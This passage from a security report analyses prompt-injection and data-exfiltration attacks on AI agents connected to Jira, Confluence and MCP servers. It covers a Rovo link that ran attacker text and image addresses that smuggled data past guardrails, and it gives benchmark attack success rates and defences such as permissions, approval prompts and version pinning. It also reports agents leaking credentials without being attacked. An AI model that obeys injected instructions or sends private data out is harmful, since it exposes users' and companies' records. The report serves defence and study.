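The other Rovo attack began with a link. Rovo's web address accepted a parameter, text at the end of the address that filled in the chat box. Such links have legitimate uses, such as a "summarise this project" button on a team's page. But Rovo also ran the text as soon as the page opened, so anyone who could get an employee to click a link could give instructions to that employee's assistant.

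The security company Varonis named the flaw RovoBlast and presented it at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that Rovo gave no warning and did not mark the conversation as having started from an outside link. If the link left out the company's identifier, Atlassian sent the user to their own default organisation, so one link could work on employees of many companies.

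Varonis extracted the data with ResearchAgent, a tool built into Rovo that visits websites and does multi-step research by itself. In a single run, it could collect internal records and send them to an outside site, and this would look much like normal research in the logs. In the three demonstrations, Varonis took Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint files containing personal data.

*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a report by the researcher loacker on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd, describes a different way to send data out. loacker had Rovo place the stolen text in the address of an image and then fetch the image. The prompt asked for help with a picture and never asked Rovo to send data anywhere, and this indirect wording got past the model's guardrails. In the recorded demonstration, the attacker obtained a private access key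 from a Confluence page.

The hostile text arrived in the place reserved for the user's own request, whereas most of the earlier attacks put it in a ticket, a file or a tool's result. A defence that labels such material as untrusted would therefore have done nothing here. Checking the link's domain would not have helped either, because the link pointed to Atlassian's real website. A false Jira ticket could have included the same link and passed the domain check that exposes a fake login page.

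loacker reported the flaw on 4 November 2025 and received $6,000. Atlassian fixed it on its own servers on 8 July 2026, eight months after the report, and the researcher confirmed that the fix worked. Customers had nothing to install. PromptArmor published its finding four weeks later and still described Rovo as vulnerable, so the July repair apparently did not cover hidden text in files.

The repair stopped links from inserting and running an attacker's instructions, but neither Varonis nor loacker mentions any change to ResearchAgent or to the way Rovo fetches images. An attacker who finds another way to insert instructions, such as an uploaded file, may still be able to use either one to send data out.

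Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reports that anyone has used these techniques against a real organisation.

### Why closing one exit leaves others

| Exit | How the data leaves | Where researchers showed it | What still works if the company blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket comment or message | The agent writes the data where the attacker can read it as a customer | Supabase, and Cato's attack on Jira | Any tool that contacts an outside server |
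| Web address | The agent adds the data to an address and opens it, and the attacker's server logs the request | Rovo (PromptArmor) | Replies to customers, and images that the user's browser loads |
| Image | The address of a picture contains the data, and the agent or the browser requests the picture | Rovo (loacker) | Ordinary page requests, and replies to customers |
| Browsing agent | A tool with its own web access carries the data to an outside site | Rovo (Varonis) | Simpler tools that open a single address |

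Images are harder to control than the table suggests, because the agent may be able to send data through them without using a tool. Many chat assistants format their answers in Markdown, where an image is written as a web address with a few symbols around it. When the chat window displays the answer, the user's browser requests the image from that address and sends along any data the model has put in the address. Blocking the agent's internet access does not prevent this, because the request comes from the employee's browser. PromptArmor found that Rovo displays such images, but did not demonstrate a complete attack using them.

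Companies often respond by allowing connections only to approved domains. This blocks an attacker's own website, but many trusted domains also accept data from strangers. Varonis compares RovoBlast with ten similar attacks on other AI products and lists how the data left in each. One attack sent it to a Google form, another used an image stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where anyone can rent space, and a third went through Microsoft's Teams and SharePoint. An attack called ForcedLeak sent data to a domain that was still on the approved list after its registration had expired.

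Varonis also describes an assistant that could not access the internet directly but still leaked data through trusted services and the behaviour of the user's browser. It therefore thinks "external communication" in Willison's trifecta should not be taken to mean direct internet access. Willison's wording is broad enough to cover these cases, but an administrator who takes it to mean only the agent's network connection will miss them.

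An exit is any action whose content the model chooses and whose effects an outsider can observe. Exits are hard to close because software makers organise settings by feature. An administrator who turns off web search, for example, may leave the same ability available in another feature under another name. The administrator therefore has to find every exit, including any that future updates add, because an attacker needs only one open exit.

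Blocking an exit is still worthwhile. It can stop an attack that depends on that exit, as a check on addresses would have stopped PromptArmor's, and it may leave the attacker with a slower or more conspicuous one. But only limiting what the agent can read protects against every exit, including those nobody has discovered. Varonis therefore puts this first in its advice to Atlassian's customers, and recommends giving Rovo no access to legal, personnel or financial records.

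In the company with three connections, an administrator could remove the assistant's web tools, stop the chat window from loading outside images, and require a person to approve every comment that customers can see. The agent could still leak a customer's record by including it in a search sent to the documentation server. The administrator could limit the length of searches or screen them for customer data, but no setting fully prevents this leak while engineers can still search the manuals.

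## How often these attacks succeed in tests

Most of the attacks described so far are demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often. Other researchers have repeated attacks hundreds or thousands of times to measure the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Their results range from 0% to 100%, partly because the researchers define success differently.

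For a false ticket to do harm, the attacker's text has to steer the agent into writing it, the host has to allow the call, and the person who opens the ticket has to comply. The chance of the whole attack is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(agent is steered) × P(call is allowed, once the agent is steered) × P(reader complies, once the ticket exists)

As a hypothetical example, if the text steers the agent 10% of the time, half of the resulting calls go through, and one reader in five complies, the attack succeeds in 1% of attempts (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01). Most benchmarks measure only how often the text steers the agent, using a host that lets every call through. The agent in this example would score 10% on such a test, ten times the attack's success rate. In an attack like Cato's, the agent itself hands over the data, so no reader has to comply and the benchmark figure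 is closer to the real risk.

A steering rate from one study and a click rate from a phishing experiment can't be combined in the formula, because the second and third factors depend on the text that succeeded at the first. A believable fault report may steer the agent, look routine to the engineer who approves it and convince the reader, while a blunt command that works on a weak model may alarm everyone who sees it.

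### Hostile servers in the laboratory

Three benchmarks test attacks on agents that use MCP servers. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds one attack to each of 245 tasks, such as managing a code repository or analysing a company's finances. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses hostile versions of popular tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) uses small, purpose-built servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency that deliberately contain common programming mistakes.

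| Benchmark | Models | Tests | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-SafetyBench (Zong and colleagues) | 13, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 245 cases, three runs each | An automatic check finds the attack's effect in the record of the run | 30% to 48%, depending on the model |
| MSB (Zhang and colleagues) | 10, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2,000 attack cases | The attacker's goal appears in the test environment, for example as a changed file | 40% on average, 20% to 61% by model |
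| MCP Pitfall Lab (Hao and Tan) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano | 2,579 completed runs | A security rule is broken, and the record traces this to the attacker's input | 32% on average |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and are now outdated. The averages look alike, but they cover very different attacks.

In nearly half of the attacks in MCP-SafetyBench, the only goal is to make the user's task fail. In another 12%, the attacker is assumed to have altered the host itself, and these attacks succeeded 82% of the time. Someone who runs a documentation server or emails a help desk does not have that access. Among poisoned tool descriptions, those that redirected the agent to another tool succeeded 71% of the time, while the other kinds averaged 19%.

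In MSB's retrieval injection test, the one most like a hostile ticket, a legitimate tool returns data that contains the attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded 20% of the time on average, but it never worked on five of the ten models and worked on DeepSeek-V3.1 in 75% of cases. Every model's score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 cases per model.

In MSB, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 37% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely by attack type. GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool result that posed as the user (0.3%), but it nearly always filled in an argument that the tool didn't need (99%). In the paper's example, that argument is the name of the language model, which isn't really a secret, so many of these successes may do no real harm. The results still fit the earlier finding by Rostamzadeh and colleagues that models are more likely to resist commands than anything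 that looks like ordinary data.

MCP Pitfall Lab has the strictest definition of success, because Hao and Tan checked the recorded tool calls rather than relying on the agent's account of what it had done. Attacks that combined several cues or steps succeeded less often (27%) than those with a single entry point (37%). Hao and Tan suggest that longer attacks give the agent more chances to deviate from the attacker's plan, which matters for attacks that pass through several servers.

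More capable models were often easier to attack. Zong and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.57) between how often models completed tasks and how often attacks on them succeeded. One reason is that the attacker's goal also requires tool calls, so a model that is bad at using tools fails at both the user's task and the attacker's. GPT-5 was one exception in MSB. It completed 84% of the users' tasks, about as many as DeepSeek-V3.1, but attacks on it succeeded much less often.

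The simplest defence tested was a safety warning, which Zong and colleagues put before the user's request. The average attack success rate fell only from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning helped against attempts to steal credentials, but some other attacks succeeded more often. Zhang and colleagues used a trained classifier to block suspicious calls. It reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 29%, but also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 57% to 49%.

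Hao and Tan repaired the servers instead, mainly by restricting where the servers could send things and checking sensitive arguments. In a smaller set of runs, the attack success rate fell from 33% to zero for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but rose from 8% to 25% for documents. With 36 runs per workflow, the rise may be due to chance. A scan of the repaired code found no remaining faults in any of the three servers, even though some attacks still succeeded.

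### Chains built from real servers

Researchers can give a laboratory server any tools they want, so tests on one don't show what real servers offer. For *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools and looked for tools that supply any part of the lethal trifecta. A language model flagged 5,666 tools from their descriptions. The researchers then ran the flagged tools in Cursor, with people checking the results, and confirmed 1,062.

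These tools came from 370 servers, or 27% of the total. Of those servers, 128 could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. Only two could do all three, so an attack usually requires the user to have connected several servers. Among the servers that could send data out, project-management servers were the second most common type, after email and messaging servers, because creating a task puts text where other people can read it.

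The count is probably too low because nearly a third of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not easily get, and others would not run. The count also doesn't directly measure how many users are exposed. Someone who connects three popular servers may have all the parts an attack needs, even if most of the servers in the collection are harmless.

The researchers then built ten chains of three tools each, favouring popular servers. Nine of the chains crossed between servers. In each test, a user asked Cursor to read a page or message containing the attacker's instructions, and Cursor could call tools without approval. Nine of the ten chains succeeded at least once in ten trials, which the study counted as a success. This is a lenient standard, like the one in *Les Dissonances*. Of the 100 trials, 36 succeeded.

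Three chains ended by creating an item in a work tracker, which makes them the nearest thing to a measured Jira attack:

| Reads the attacker's text from | Takes private data from | Puts it in | Successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email | The log of the agent's recent tool calls | A new issue | 3 |
| A web page | A database | A ticket in Linear, an issue tracker | 1 |
| A web page | The project list in Linear | An item in Monday.com, a work-management service | 2 |

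The second chain closely resembles the company with three connections, and it worked once. The most successful chain, at eight in ten, fetched a web page, read a local file and emailed the contents. Zhao, Hou and colleagues think chains work better when the tools belong together, and the one chain that never worked ended by naming a folder in a record collection. If they are right, a false bug report should be easier to produce than these figures suggest, because reading a manual page and then filing a ticket is normal work. However, the tickets in these tests carried stolen data, and none asked a colleague for a password.

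A further test ran one chain on seven model settings and five hosts, using three wordings of the attack. It failed in all 75 attempts on GPT-5 and all 75 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded on DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in at least two of five attempts with every host and wording tested. The researchers conclude that the model matters most, though their results for GPT-4.1 suggest that the host matters too. On that model, two of the wordings each worked four times out of five in Codex but almost never in the other hosts.

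### Credentials that spread with no attacker

An agent can also move secrets across a boundary without being attacked. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight non-malicious servers, including ones for files, databases, web browsing and the command line. They placed fake credentials in the data and assigned ordinary tasks, such as exporting an administration page or writing a deployment script. Each credential was unique, so they could trace it by searching the agent's later tool calls for the same string.

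The study covers 147 tasks and 3,615 runs on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models are newer than those in the attack benchmarks, though no longer the latest. Some tasks told the agent to copy everything, and GPT-5.4 passed on credentials in 81% of those runs. The main measure excludes these tasks because the agent was following instructions. It counts only tasks that asked for something like a summary, a report or a script, which the agent could have produced without the credentials.

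On that measure, credentials spread in 11.5% of runs with GPT-5.2, 13.5% with GPT-5.4 and 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7, the highest of the five. The route the information took mattered more than the model. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in 74% of runs that moved information from a web page into a file or database, and in none where the credentials were only nearby. A web page arrives as one block of text, and the agent has to pick the secrets out of it.

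Some of these crossings were between two tools or two folders on the same server, so the figures don't only measure crossings between separate servers. The search also missed any secret that the agent had encoded or reworded, and the researchers invented the tasks. But a help desk could still leak credentials this way. If an engineer asks the agent to summarise an error log in a Jira ticket, the agent could copy an access key from the log into the ticket. Anyone who can read the ticket would then have the key, without planting any instructions.

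Prompting worked much better here than it did against attackers, provided that it was specific. A general reminder about privacy reduced the spread a little with GPT-5.4 and not at all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Detailed rules, with examples of safe output, had these effects on all leaks in one set of tasks:

| Model | No instructions | General reminder | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 1.9% |
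| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 26.9% |

On the main measure, the detailed rules cut GPT-5.4's rate from 13.9% to 0.3%, and the model still completed about 80% of its tasks. The rules may have worked partly because no hostile text contradicted them.

Li, Sun and colleagues also tested a guard that doesn't rely on the model to prevent leaks. It runs in the orchestration layer, the software that passes calls between the model and the servers, and acts when a credential the agent has read appears in something it is about to write. They tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the browser tasks, in 39 pairs of runs with and without the guard. With the guard, the share of runs that leaked fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. The guard is therefore only a partial defence, and this was a small trial on one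 model.

### What developers report for newer models

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's abilities and safety tests. It reports that no prompt injection succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's next models improved again, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their September system card. The review also notes a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which too readily accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A hostile ticket could easily contain such a claim.

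Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result but does not prove the true success rate is zero. If each scenario is one independent trial, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce zero successes about one time in twenty.

Success rates also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one attack had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. These rates don't apply directly to an agent that reads tickets and queries a database, since it works in neither setting.

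The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of up to 92% in an earlier Gray Swan test of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both models are outdated, and the figure is not comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, which comes from a newer model and a different number of attempts. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

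Tests of prompt injection use planted instructions, so they also leave out false tickets that start from false information alone.

### When the attacker can try again

A low rate for one attempt gives little comfort if the attacker can make many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the invented 1% attack above and 100 attempts:

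1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

The attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Reducing any one of the three factors to a tenth of its value would lower the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%.

Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred (the match with the 63% above is a coincidence). If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred.

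A likely explanation is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has a 10% chance per attempt in half of all scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is 5% on the first attempt. After a hundred attempts, the attack has succeeded in almost all of the vulnerable scenarios, so the overall success rate levels off at about 50%. A company in the vulnerable half faces a much higher risk than the average.

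Staff reactions also make the success of one attempt depend on earlier ones. A hundred strange tickets at one help desk would soon attract attention, and fewer readers would comply after the first warning. An attacker can avoid this by sending one ticket to each of a hundred companies. But if those companies use the same model and host, the attack will tend to either fail everywhere or work in many places at once.

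An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The three MCP benchmarks mostly use attacks written in advance, so they may underestimate how often such an attacker would succeed. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an attacker program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Against Opus 4.5, the program succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

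The attacker can also refine the ticket in private, on their own copy of the host. The company may then receive only the best of several hundred drafts, and the single-attempt rate in a system card would be too low an estimate of that ticket's chance of success. Private tests can't fully reproduce the company's conditions, since the attacker doesn't know its approval settings, what else will be in the agent's context or who will open the ticket.

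## Limiting permissions and requiring approval

Most companies use a model that somebody else trained, so they can do little to make it ignore injected text. But they can decide which tools the agent has, whose permissions those tools use, and which tool calls need a person's approval. If software outside the model enforces these limits, they still hold after an attacker has misled the model. Each limit also makes the agent less useful.

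### Six boundaries for the help desk's agent

The company with three connections faces two main attacks. Whoever controls the documentation server can get the agent to file a false ticket, and a customer can submit a ticket that makes the agent leak other customers' records.

| Boundary | Step it breaks | Task the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| A separate agent for each server | The manual page no longer enters a context that includes Jira's tools | Read a ticket, check the manual and file a bug in one request |
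| Read-only database access | The agent cannot alter records or copy stolen rows into a field the attacker can see | Correct a customer's details |
| Jira rights in one project | The agent cannot file a false ticket in other teams' queues or read their tickets | Search the whole company's Jira for similar faults |
| A Jira account of the agent's own | The false ticket no longer carries a colleague's name | Post as the engineer |
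| An allowlist of tools that omits ticket creation | The model has no tool for filing the false ticket | File bug reports |
| No writing to tickets that outsiders can read | Stolen records cannot leave in a reply | Answer customers |

Using separate agents removes the shared context that cross-plugin injection needs. The engineer asks one agent about the manual and tells another what to file in Jira. If the engineer pastes the documentation agent's answer into the Jira agent, the attacker's text goes with it, but the engineer has a chance to read it first. If the agents pass text between them automatically, separating them achieves very little. Separation also wouldn't stop an attack like Cato's, which needs only Atlassian's server.

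In the test by Felendler and colleagues, the agent created an administrator account. The company's database server is already read-only, which prevents this, but the service account can still read every customer's record. A tighter rule would let the agent read only the record of the customer whose ticket is open, so a hostile ticket could expose only its author's data. The server, rather than the model, would have to determine which ticket is open, because an attacker can mislead the model. Under this rule, the agent could no longer check whether other customers have the same fault.

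With Atlassian's server, an agent that signs in as the engineer has the engineer's rights. The simplest way to restrict it to fewer projects is to give it its own account. But if all the engineers share that account, it needs access to every project that any of them works on, and an engineer could use it to read tickets their own account can't open. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, calls this the classic confused-deputy position. It recommends giving a shared server only the access its tools need, and separating the routes for reading and writing. Giving each engineer a separate agent account avoids the problem but takes more work to administer.

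An allowlist has to identify the server as well as the tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tool names need to be unique only within one server, and hosts should not rely on the name a server gives itself to tell servers apart. If the list permits "search" without specifying a server, a hostile server can offer its own tool called "search". An allowlist also can't separate good uses of a tool from bad ones, because the same tool files both real and false tickets.

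A reasonable compromise for this company would be to let the agent create tickets only in a triage project, under its own account, and write only internal comments elsewhere. A person would review each new ticket before moving it to a team's queue. The reviewer could still miss a false ticket, but it would first reach one person who expects to check it, rather than a whole team that takes it for a colleague's work. The help desk would be somewhat slower, and engineers would have to send replies to customers themselves.

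Jira or the database should enforce some of these boundaries, but the host has to keep contexts apart and block unapproved calls. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host as the last point where a program can check a call before it takes effect. They compared published defences with the parts of the system that need them and found that most protect individual tools, while the host, the network connection and the supply of servers have much less protection.

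### What an approval prompt shows

A host can also let the agent keep a risky tool but ask the user to approve each call. The prompt typically names the tool, shows the arguments the model wrote, and lets the user allow the call, refuse it, or stop being asked about that tool.

The engineer would see a prompt to approve creating the false ticket, with a project, a title and several paragraphs of description. The request looks harmless because the engineer was just asking about the function that the ticket describes, and because creating a ticket deletes nothing and anyone can close it later. The link to the false login page is in the description, among technical details that are mostly correct. The prompt doesn't show that the warning came from an outside server, so the engineer may assume that the agent worked it out.

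An approval prompt to delete a project looks dangerous because the deletion itself does the damage. A false ticket is harder to judge because it does damage only when somebody acts on it. The engineer has to consider how another person will read the text as well as whether the action is normal.

People are less likely to read approval prompts carefully when they see many of them. In an invented example, an engineer handles 30 tickets a day and the agent asks for approval four times on each, which adds up to 26,400 prompts in 220 working days. If one is hostile, an engineer who approves everything unread makes the right choice more than 99.99% of the time. With each approval, the engineer also learns that reading the prompt was unnecessary, and the next step is to switch on auto-run.

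No known study has measured how often people approve harmful tool calls, or how soon they stop reading the approval prompts. The nearest evidence is a March post by the protocol's maintainers about tool annotations, the labels a server uses to describe what its tools do (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The post reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while companies that adopt MCP want more annotations than currently exist. It also reports that about 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server enable its read-only mode, which suggests that most people don't choose the safer setting when it is optional, though many of them presumably need the agent to write.

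In Zenity's second test on Cursor, the dummy credentials had not left the computer because the transfer was still waiting for approval. The test did not show whether an ordinary developer would have refused the transfer.

Hosts could help users catch harmful calls by requesting approval less often and showing more detail in each prompt. For a new ticket, the prompt could list every external link in the description, with its domain, above the text. But to request approval less often, the host needs a way to identify which calls are risky.

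### Why a server's own labels are not enough

MCP servers can annotate their tools to help with this decision. Four hints indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. By default, a host should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and interact with the outside world.

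Hosts use these hints in different ways. According to an earlier draft of the post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Copilot in Microsoft's code editor VS Code runs tools marked read-only without asking and requests confirmation for all others. ChatGPT's developer mode displays a "read" or "write" badge. Claude Code uses the read-only hint to decide which tools it can run at the same time.

Each server supplies its own hints, so a hostile server can mislabel its tools. If the documentation server built by Errico and colleagues marked its feedback tool as read-only, a host with Copilot's rule would send the collected files through it without asking the user for approval. The tools that read the files might be correctly marked as read-only, in which case the user would not be asked to approve any step.

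The specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it doesn't say how a host should decide which servers to trust. In practice, according to Model Context Protocol, most hosts trust a server because it has been installed. They would therefore trust the documentation server, which the company chose to install. When reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, questioned how a host could use a hint it can't trust.

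False hints on the documentation server's tools do not change the hints on Atlassian's tools. A host that requires approval for every tool that writes would therefore still prompt before creating a ticket.

Accurate labels can also understate a tool's risk. The maintainers advise developers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds things, and creating a ticket fits that description. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how OpenAI's Codex command-line tool uses these labels to sort calls. Codex always requires approval for destructive tools, but it applies the user's approval policy to tools that write and are neither destructive nor open to the outside world. A ticket tool with those labels could therefore run without approval under a permissive policy, even though a false ticket may do more harm than many deletions.

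The documentation search changes nothing, so its read-only label is accurate. In Vaughan's account, Codex checks that label first and may approve the call automatically. But the search terms go to an outside company and could contain a customer's record. To catch this leak, the host would have to give the outside-world hint priority over the read-only hint.

A company with only three servers can classify the tools itself instead of relying on the vendors' hints. It can require approval for ticket creation and for searches that leave the company, regardless of the hints. The maintainers advise using hints for convenience and relying on network controls or a sandbox for anything that needs a guarantee.

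### What the July 2026 specification requires

The 28 July 2026 revision rebuilt much of the protocol, but host and server developers still make most decisions about permissions.

| Subject | Required | Recommended | Left to the implementer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing | A person can refuse any call, and the host shows the arguments and asks before sensitive operations | Which operations are sensitive, and what the prompt looks like |
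| Annotations | Hosts distrust them unless the server is trusted | Nothing further | Which servers to trust |
| Access control | Servers check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Nothing further | What adequate access control means for each tool |
| Login | Nothing, because authorization is optional | Remote servers that support it follow the protocol's OAuth rules | Whether to have a login at all |
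| Access tokens, if used | Servers accept only tokens issued for them, and pass on no others | Hosts request only the rights they need | How finely to divide those rights |
| Changes to the tool list | Nothing | Servers that support change notices send them to hosts that subscribe | Whether to ask the user again |

The overview page of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), has stricter but non-binding wording. It says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but "must" is in lower case, and the page says the word is binding only in capital letters. The page also says that the protocol cannot enforce the principle.

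The token rules are stricter, though they apply only to servers that use authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to check that each token was meant for it, so a hostile documentation server can't use a token it receives to access Jira. This doesn't prevent cross-plugin injection, in which the host sends the correct token to the correct server but makes the call because of injected instructions.

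The authorization rules also let an agent start with few rights and gain more when it needs them. The agent might start with permission to read tickets. When it first tries to create one, Atlassian's server could refuse and name the missing right, and the host would send the engineer to authorize it. This interrupts people less often than a prompt for every call. However, the specification recommends that hosts keep the rights they already have when requesting new ones, so an engineer who grants the right for a genuine ticket also allows the agent to create a false one later. If the server doesn't specify which rights it needs, the host normally requests every right the server lists.

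Model Context Protocol now requires web requests to servers to name the tool in a header, which helps companies enforce an allowlist outside the host. A gateway, a checkpoint that inspects traffic between hosts and servers, can block a forbidden tool without reading the rest of the request, and an engineer can't switch it off in the assistant's settings. A server can also choose to copy simple arguments into headers. If a Jira server did this with the project name, the gateway could block tickets for other projects. These headers still wouldn't show whether a ticket in an allowed project is true.

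Security researchers disagree about whether the revision made MCP safer. The internet company Akamai says it reduces the risks of stolen sessions and unsolicited prompts from servers. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the revision shifts responsibility for security from the protocol to developers. Servers that used to track work through a session now give the model a handle, a string that identifies something like an open shopping cart. Kale warns that injected text in a Jira ticket could expose a handle, which an attacker could then use as a credential.

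That attack works only on some servers. The protocol's security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and advises them to tie each handle to the user who created it. A server that follows this guidance would reject the attacker, but a server without a login has no user to check. Kale is right that more now depends on developers reading the rules. More importantly for the help desk, none of the changes stops text from the documentation server from reaching the model when it selects actions in Jira.

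### Servers that do not check the caller

The host's limits apply only to calls that go through the host. If other programs can reach the server and the server doesn't check who is calling, an attacker can bypass the approval prompts, the allowlist and the model.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion and identifies three patterns in how servers handle authorization. Some servers don't check authorization at all. Many check once, store the access and use it for every later call, whoever makes it. A smaller group ties the access to a particular caller and requires a new authorization from anyone else.

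To measure the problem, the researchers built a tool that follows a call through a server's code to any sensitive operation and looks for an authorization check along the way. For some servers, they also ran the calls to see whether they succeeded using stored access. In 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%), authorization was missing, or was stored or reused without being tied to the caller. The share was 52% among servers for developers. In a preliminary analysis of 87 popular open-source projects, the researchers also found eight with authentication faults that could let attackers run commands on the server.

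Storing one user's login is reasonable in a program that serves only that user on their own computer, so the 46.4% doesn't mean that strangers can reach nearly half of all servers. The practice becomes dangerous when several people or programs share the server, or when the server accepts calls over a network. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of MCP's public registry, looked for a narrower set of faults, such as switched-off authentication and servers that listen on every network connection. It found them in 9.6% of 14,353 servers, or about 6.8% after correction for false alarms.

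The company's in-house database server is a plausible target. If it logs in to the database once and then answers every request, any program on the office network that can reach it may be able to query every customer's record. These queries don't go through the engineer's assistant, so the engineer sees no approval prompt.

Similar faults made mcp-atlassian, the unofficial Jira and Confluence server, dangerous to run on a shared network. Its web mode accepted calls from any machine that could reach it and asked for no login by default, which gave callers access to more than 40 tools. Pluto Security, whose researchers came across the program in almost every environment they examined, found two further flaws:

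- CVE-2026-27825, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, let a caller save a downloaded attachment anywhere the server could write, including over files that the computer later runs.
- CVE-2026-27826, rated 8.2, let a caller replace the address of the company's Jira site with another address, to which the server then sent its requests.

Together, the flaws let anyone on the same local network run code on the computer that hosted the server, without a Jira account or prompt injection. Pluto Security had seen no real attacks when it published its findings.

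The researchers contacted the maintainer on 10 February 2026 and filed full reports on 19 February. Version 0.17.0, released on 24 February, fixed both flaws by restricting where the server can save files and which addresses it can contact. Neither fix adds a login, so a company still has to block untrusted access to the server's network port. Atlassian's own server avoids these flaws because it runs in Atlassian's cloud and requires callers to authenticate.

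### Servers that change under the same name

A server may change after a company has thoroughly checked it. Kraishan's census covers the 21,643 servers in the public registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent: the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

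Most silent changes are probably harmless. The category includes any rewritten description, and 36.4% of the servers had one. A more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry names but moved their web addresses to different hosts. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so the census could not measure changes to the text that most influences the model. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and found no tool poisoning. This is good evidence that obvious poisoning is rare in the registry, but the scanner looks for known patterns, so it could miss disguised instructions. It also can't check what a remote server returns when an agent calls it.

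Version pinning is the usual defence against unwanted changes. For a server that runs on the user's computer, the company installs one exact version and can also record its digest, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Pinning one of the fifteen clean versions of the unofficial Postmark server would have protected its users.

For a remote server, the host can instead record the server's address and a digest of its tool definitions, then stop and ask the user if either changes. Kraishan recommends pinning the address and treating a server that moves to another host as a new one that needs fresh consent. The specification does not require this. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 Elastic Security Labs finding that most hosts did not ask again after a tool description changed. A host also can't rely on the protocol's change notices, because a hostile server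 can withhold them.

Pinning also preserves old faults. A company that had pinned mcp-atlassian to version 0.16.1 would have kept both flaws until somebody changed the pin. Pluto Security warned that even the "latest" packaged copy on Docker Hub, a site for distributing ready-to-run software, was four months old and still vulnerable. Someone therefore has to follow security notices and review each update before changing the pin.

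Even a well-maintained pin covers only the parts of a server that stay fixed, such as its address and tool definitions, and tool results are supposed to change. The delayed attacks in *TrustShiftProbe* never changed the tool descriptions, so a digest of those descriptions would not have detected them. If an attacker takes over the company's documentation server and adds a false fault notice to one manual page, the address and tool definitions can all still match the pin, and the agent receives the notice as an ordinary search result.

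## Tracking where data came from between tools

The manual page with the false fault notice can pass every permission check, because an approved server returned it and the agent is allowed to use every tool involved. When the agent then files a ticket, Jira has no record that the text came from an outside firm.

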